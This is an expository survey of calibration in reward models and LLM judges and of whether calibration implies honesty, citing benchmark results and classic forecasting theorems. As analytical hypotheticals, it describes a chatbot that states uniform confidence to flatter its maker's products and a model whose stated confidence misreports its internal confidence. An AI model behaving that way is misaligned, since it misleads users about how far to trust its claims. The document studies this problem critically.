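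Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the calibration of reward models at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers trained reward models on these choices and then checked, on new pairs, how often people had chosen the response with the higher reward. Reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those also trained on comparisons of harmfulness were slightly underconfident.

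The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the test left out the closest comparisons. The result also holds only for responses like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that the reward models became unreliable when reinforcement learning pushed the rewards much higher.

A reward model that is well calibrated to its raters can also prefer wrong answers. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The company's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. In one test, the reward model strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections that contained factual errors to a response in which the assistant admitted it didn't know. This fits the later finding that reward models favour confident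 answers, which can make the models trained with them overconfident.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to four responses and applied it to reward models on RewardBench 2, a test in which one of the four is best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Some link is expected, because an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right.

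*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.76% for its reward model after Platt scaling on half of the test pairs. This shows that a simple map can calibrate the reward differences, but they may not have been calibrated before scaling. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, so an 80% preference for A also counts as a 20% preference for B. Otherwise, a test that always listed the preferred response first would favour a model that always gave the first response a 100% probability of being preferred.

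### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One response in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, so the standard here is correctness and not popularity. They measured stated confidence, sampled confidence from ten verdicts, and answer-label probability. Some of the results, in percent, were:

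| Judge | Accuracy, single verdict | ECE, stated | ECE, sampled | ECE, answer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |

Repeating the question helped little because these judges nearly always gave the same verdict, whether or not it was correct. Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three signals for each judge in the table. Landesberg also found smaller errors for stated probabilities (0.12) than for token probabilities (0.27).

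GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy of 27% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If their scoring counted unclear verdicts as wrong, for example, the ECEs of the weaker judges would be too high. The pairs are also meant to be difficult, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, so the same judges may be better calibrated on ordinary comparisons.

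Combining judges helped in some cases. When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B read the other models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, it reached 86.3% accuracy with an ECE of 6.4%, compared with 80.0% and 10.8% for a majority vote. GPT-4o did no better in this role than when judging alone.

### Calibration, accuracy and bias

A judge can be well calibrated even if it is barely more accurate than chance. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested CLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that picks a response by comparing numerical representations of the texts. On the pairs in RewardBench, it was right 54.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.235. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.032 without changing any verdicts. The fitted temperature was 20.1, which turns a confidence of 95% into 54%, so the corrected confidence mostly reflects that the judge is close to guessing.

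The corrected confidence was therefore little help in deciding when to trust CLM. Nandakishore built a system that sent doubtful cases to a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B. To keep 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy, the system had to send it 92% to 100% of the cases, depending on the test.

Biases are a separate problem again:

- Position: when Nandakishore swapped the order of the responses, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 changed its choice in 21.9% of cases. CLM almost never did, but it was far less accurate.
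- Length: Qwen3-8B chose the longer response in 56% of pairs, and in 34% of those where the shorter one was better.
- Source: a judge may favour its own outputs, or those of another particular model, more than people do.

Averaging over both orders of the responses reduces position bias, as it does with multiple-choice options, but it doesn't remove length bias, and a judge with length bias can still be well calibrated overall. Assuming the better response was the longer one in roughly 44% of Nandakishore's pairs, Qwen3-8B was right about 66% of the time when it chose the longer response and 84% when it chose the shorter one. If it had always stated 74% confidence, which was its overall accuracy, it would have been calibrated on average but overconfident when it chose the longer response.

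*CHARM* (2025) corrects a reward model's bias towards a particular chatbot's responses. It compares the reward model's preferences with win rates predicted from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on responses from anonymous models. If the reward model prefers the chatbot's responses in 75% of pairs but the votes imply 60%, the method shifts all of that chatbot's rewards by the same amount until the rate falls to 60%. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which responses were overrated.

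### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often use a grader to estimate what share of a model's responses are good. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are good, and the grader passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones:

| | Good | Bad | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 40 | 45 |

The grader reports a pass rate of 55%, although the truth is 50%. If both rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the truth:

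true rate = (reported rate − pass rate of bad responses) / (pass rate of good responses − pass rate of bad responses) = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50.

This grader overestimates a model's rate of good responses when the true rate is below two thirds and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. It also shrinks differences between models, so two models whose true rates are 10 points apart appear only 7 points apart.

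In practice, researchers have to estimate the grader's two pass rates from responses that people have also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. With 50 good and 50 bad marked responses, the corrected 50% in the example would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, no matter how many responses the grader marked. Having people mark 100 random responses would give an equally precise estimate without the grader.

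A language model judge saves human work only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human grading alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

Averaging a calibrated grader's probabilities is another way to estimate the share of responses that are good. In the example, 45 of the 55 passed responses are good, so the grader should give each passed response a probability of 82%. Five of the 45 failed responses are good, so it should give each of those 11%. The average over all 100 is 50%, which is the correct share. But if the next model gives good responses only 20% of the time, the same grader passes 34% of its responses, and the same probabilities average 35%. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 20%, provided the grader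 passes good and bad responses at the same rates as before.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated judge produces biased rankings and win rates. This is true when researchers average the judge's probabilities. When they only count its verdicts, the bias comes from wrong verdicts, and recalibration can remove it only if it changes those verdicts.

The grader's pass rates can also differ between the models under test. Suppose two models both give good responses half the time, and the grader passes 90% of good responses from either model. But it passes 20% of the first model's bad responses and 35% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more fluently. The reported rates are 55% and 62.5%. Correcting both with the first model's pass rates gives 50% and 61%, even though the models are equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore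 advises researchers not to share one correction between models without justifying it.

### Recalibrating with a few labels

A small labelled set from the task at hand can be more useful for calibration than a larger one from another task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 models state the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including school mathematics, summaries and code. Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another harmed calibration in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task harmed it in 9%.

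The low harm rate is weaker evidence than it looks. For the eight main judges, the average Brier score before recalibration was 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. A high temperature would therefore improve most of these judges' scores without making the judges informative. The labels also came from fixed rules instead of human markers, and for two tasks the rules relied mainly on how many words an answer shared with a reference text.

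Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks could predict these failures. The correlation was only 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55.

### When people disagree

So far each comparison has had one right answer, but people often disagree about which response is better. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B in each of 100 pairs. A judge that gives A a 70% probability every time is calibrated if each pair's label comes from one randomly chosen rater. If the label is instead the majority's choice, it is A in all 100 pairs, and the same judge looks underconfident by 30 percentage points. A judge that always gave A 100% would look perfectly calibrated on the majority labels, although its scores would not reflect that 30% of people disagree.

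The split among raters is the right target for matters of taste but not for matters of fact. If 30% of raters accept a faulty proof, a grader should not give the proof a 30% chance of being correct. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that raters agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes, so it estimates the share of responses that pass that procedure.

One label for each pair is enough to check a judge's average calibration, but not whether its confidence reflects how much people disagree about each pair. Suppose everyone prefers response A in half the pairs, and 60% of people prefer A in the other half. A judge that always gives A an 80% chance of being preferred is calibrated, yet it is 20 points off on every pair. To detect this, researchers need several raters for each pair.

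Even a perfectly trained reward model can't represent every kind of disagreement. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 30% in the order B, C, A, and 30% in the order C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. Rewards that match these two preferences imply that 84% prefer A to C, but only 40% do.

Several reward models together can represent such a split. Thies and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that trains a group of reward models so that their combined prediction matches the split among raters. In this example, ten reward models would be enough, with four ranking the responses A, B, C, three ranking them B, C, A, and three ranking them C, A, B.

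## Whether calibration is enough for honesty

An honest forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain says so, even if the audience hopes for sunshine. Nobody can look inside the forecaster's head to check, but anyone can count how often it rains on those days. Researchers can check a language model's calibration in the same way, so it is tempting to use calibration as a test of honesty:

1. An honest speaker conveys its own degree of belief.
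2. The confidence that a calibrated model conveys matches the facts.
3. So a calibrated model is honest about its uncertainty.

Calibration is not enough for honesty. Honesty here means that what a speaker says matches what it believes, while calibration compares what it says with what is true. Inferring honesty from calibration would also require the model's beliefs to match the facts. Even that would not be enough, because calibration applies to sets of answers and honesty to each answer. "Belief" is a loose word for a language model, and here it means the model's internal confidence, which researchers estimate from signals such as sampled confidence.

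### Calibrated answers that mislead

Suppose a model is internally 90% confident on 50 questions and 50% confident on another 50, and it gets 45 of the first group and 25 of the second right. It states 70% confidence every time. Its internal confidence is calibrated, and so is its stated confidence, since 70 of the 100 answers are right. Yet every statement misreports the internal confidence by 20 points and doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe hedging on every response as a calibration failure, but this model is calibrated by their own definition.

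A calibrated model can also misreport its confidence in a way that favours someone. Suppose a company's chatbot makes 100 claims that flatter the company's products, with an internal confidence of 65%, and 100 unflattering claims, with an internal confidence of 95%. Internal confidence is accurate for both groups, so 65 + 95 = 160 of the 200 claims are true. If the chatbot states 80% confidence for every claim, it is calibrated, but customers will trust the flattering claims too much and the unflattering ones too little.

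### Sincere forecasters who are wrong

A speaker can also be honest without being calibrated. A model that faithfully states its internal confidence is still overconfident if that confidence is too high.

Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability. The theorem seems to tie sincerity to calibration more closely, but it only concerns what the forecaster believes about his own calibration, and he can be wrong.

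Dawid thought the theorem counted against coherence as a standard of rationality. Suppose the maximum temperature in Denver is above the forecaster's median on 80 of 100 days. The forecaster's own probabilities gave each day an independent 50% chance of this, so the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. The sensible response is to raise future forecasts. But the forecaster already knew the earlier results when he made each forecast, so correcting for them now would give the same event two different probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical system's and revise them when they fail, even though this is incoherent.

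In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. If that person forecasts this, the forecast is sincere, but it will soon be wrong.

### Calibration without knowledge

Rewarding calibration can even encourage dishonesty. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that, over a short run, a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to hide their real opinions. Suppose a forecaster has announced an 80% chance of rain on nine days, and it rained on all nine. He now thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 10%. His ECE over the ten days will be:

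| Announcement | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, his real opinion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, and it has rained on more than 80% of the days when he announced 80%. Announcing 80% again gives him a better ECE than announcing 10%, whether or not it rains, because one more day at 80% helps make up for too much rain on the earlier ones. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. By his own estimate, his expected Brier score for tomorrow is 0.09 if he announces 10% and 0.58 if he announces 80%, and lower is better.

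Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated over the long run without knowing anything about the weather. If he can't randomise, some sequence of weather will always make him do badly. For example, it could rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which would make every forecast wrong by at least 50 points. Oakes (1985) had answered Dawid with a similar construction, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it.

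If the forecaster can randomise, he can bring his forecasts as close to the observed frequencies as he likes, whatever the weather. Suppose it has rained on 12 of the 20 days when he said 50%, which is two more than it should be, and on 10 of the 20 days when he said 60%, which is two fewer. He tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 60% for tomorrow:

| Weather | If the coin picks 50% | If the coin picks 60% |
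|---|---|---|
| Rain | Excess grows from 2 to 2.5 | Shortfall shrinks from 2 to 1.6 |
| Dry | Excess shrinks from 2 to 1.5 | Shortfall grows from 2 to 2.6 |

Suppose a forecaster gives daily probabilities in steps of 10 points. Unless some level already has no error, he can always find two neighbouring levels where the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low. If he tosses a coin to choose between them, he is as likely to reduce an error as to increase one, whatever happens that day, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. The gap between the levels leaves a small bias, which finer steps reduce. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that such guarantees hold even when the forecaster is predicting the behaviour of an opponent.

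This forecaster's numbers come from past errors and coin flips, so they don't reflect any belief about tomorrow. The method probably doesn't explain a chatbot's calibration, because it needs the outcome of each forecast before making the next one, and a chatbot usually doesn't get that. But because such a method exists, good calibration alone can't establish that a forecaster knows anything.

### Why a calibrated base model makes false statements

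Calibration can also conflict with truthfulness. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must produce false statements at a certain rate, even if its training data contains no errors.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses calibration in an unusual sense that doesn't involve a model's confidence in an answer. Its theorem concerns "factoids", arbitrary statements that no rule could settle, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model is calibrated in this sense if the factoids it writes with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability on average. A model that wrote every possible factoid equally often would count as calibrated, although almost everything it wrote would be false.

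The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one factoid, and all of them are true.
- The documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- There are far more false factoids than true ones.
- After training, no unseen factoid looks more likely to be true, or to appear in new text, than any other.
- The model writes without a prompt.

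The key quantity is the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. It estimates how often new text will contain a fact that the model hasn't seen. To see why, remove one document at random from the training data. Its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared once. With n documents, the simplest form of the result, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

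rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7 / √n.

Suppose a language model is trained on a million posts about lunches, half of the posts report a lunch that no other post mentions, and there are a million false lunches for every true one. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 49% of the lunches it writes about must be false. This bound is the 0.5 share of posts whose lunch appears only once, minus 0 for miscalibration and two small corrections of 0.0003 and 0.007.

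This happens because about half of the lunches in new posts will be ones the model hasn't seen. To match real text, the model has to put about half its probability on unseen lunches, nearly all of which are false, and it has no way to pick out the true ones. It could avoid falsehoods by repeating only lunches from its training data, but then those lunches would appear about twice as often as they do in real posts. Its miscalibration would be at least 0.5, and the bound would fall to zero.

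Kalai and Vempala also describe an algorithm that is almost calibrated and whose rate of false statements is no higher than the monofact rate, so the bound can't be much stronger in general. But the bound depends heavily on the assumption about unseen factoids. If they are equally likely to be true but not equally likely to appear in new text, the third term is multiplied by the number of documents. In the example it rises from 0.0003 to 300, and the bound no longer rules anything out. *Innovation* (2026) notes the same dependence on training data size and derives additional lower bounds. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the relationship between the three quantities varied considerably with the model and the data, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

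The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented books and articles, since training data usually mentions real ones more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that other causes, such as limited model capacity, may explain invented references. They also stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because developers can reduce it after pretraining, although this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

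A model can avoid these false statements by declining to answer. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, writing "I have no idea" is not a hallucination. It makes the model miscalibrated only because it would write such retractions more often than they appear in the training text, where they are rare. Whether a finished chatbot declines depends on its later training, which can push it towards guessing if wrong answers and refusals earn the same score.

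The theorem is also compatible with the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that sampled confidence in base models is usually calibrated. If a researcher asks a base model 50 times what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, it might give 50 different answers, each with a sampled confidence of 2%, which is about right. But a user who asks once sees only one of those answers, such as a tuna sandwich, stated with no sign of uncertainty.

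Kalai and Vempala suggest that, if the training data is entirely true, such a statement might be called a lie, because an honest speaker wouldn't contradict what it has learned. That seems too strong, since nothing in the training data contradicts the claim about the sandwich. The problem is that the model presents a guess as if it were reporting something it had learned.

### Definitions of honesty

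Some researchers treat calibration as only one of several requirements for honesty. Kadavath and colleagues take the term "honesty" from Askell and colleagues (2021) and use it to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and not deceiving people. They write that an honest system must judge its confidence accurately and faithfully. They treat truthfulness, which they credit to Evans and colleagues (2021), as mainly a matter of factual accuracy.

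Other definitions of honesty would classify the same model differently. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its actual ability. By that standard, a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence could be considered honest, while one that sincerely reports excessive confidence could not. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state what the model believes and what is factually accurate. An overconfident model can't do both when its belief is false, because stating that belief would be inaccurate.

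*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a perfectly calibrated model can still violate the norms of honest communication. Suppose a model's internal confidence in each answer is 70% and it is right 70% of the time, but it states every answer as plain fact. The model is calibrated internally, but users who believe its answers will be wrong 30% of the time. This is a good objection to measuring only internal confidence. It is a weaker objection to measuring the confidence that the text conveys, because if readers take plain assertions as certain, that measure would show the model to be overconfident by 30 points.

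### Testing for more than calibration

One reply to these objections is to test discrimination as well. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always gives the right forecast of 100% or 0%, and the other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The paper therefore recommends judging forecasters by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone.

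Conditional calibration is stricter than overall calibration. Dawid's example is a forecaster who predicts rain from its frequency so far. If it rained on r of the first n days, he gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1) / (n + 2). Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days that follow a rainy one. His forecasts will settle near 50% and look calibrated overall, but on days after rain they will be about 30 points too low.

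The third reply is to compare stated confidence with internal confidence directly, as tests of faithfulness do. The checks catch different problems:

| Model | Calibration | Discrimination | Conditional calibration | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states its average accuracy | Passes | Fails | Fails if some groups of questions are harder | Fails |
| Flatters its maker's products but reports its other confidences faithfully | Passes | Hardly affected | Fails if praise and criticism are separate groups | Fails |
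| Has its numbers corrected by a lookup table | Passes | Unchanged if the order stays the same | Depends on the groups | Fails |
| Sincere but overconfident | Fails | Can pass | Fails | Passes |

Faithfulness comes closest to premise 1, and it is the only check here that the sincere but overconfident model is sure to pass. However, it requires a good estimate of the model's internal confidence, and different estimates can give very different results. A model whose confidence is corrected with a lookup table also fails this check, although the corrected numbers inform users better. A doctor who knows she is usually overconfident and says 60% when her first impression is 90% isn't lying, because 60% is her considered opinion. A lookup table makes the same correction outside the model, so whether the result is honest depends on whether the speaker is the model alone or the whole product the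 user sees.
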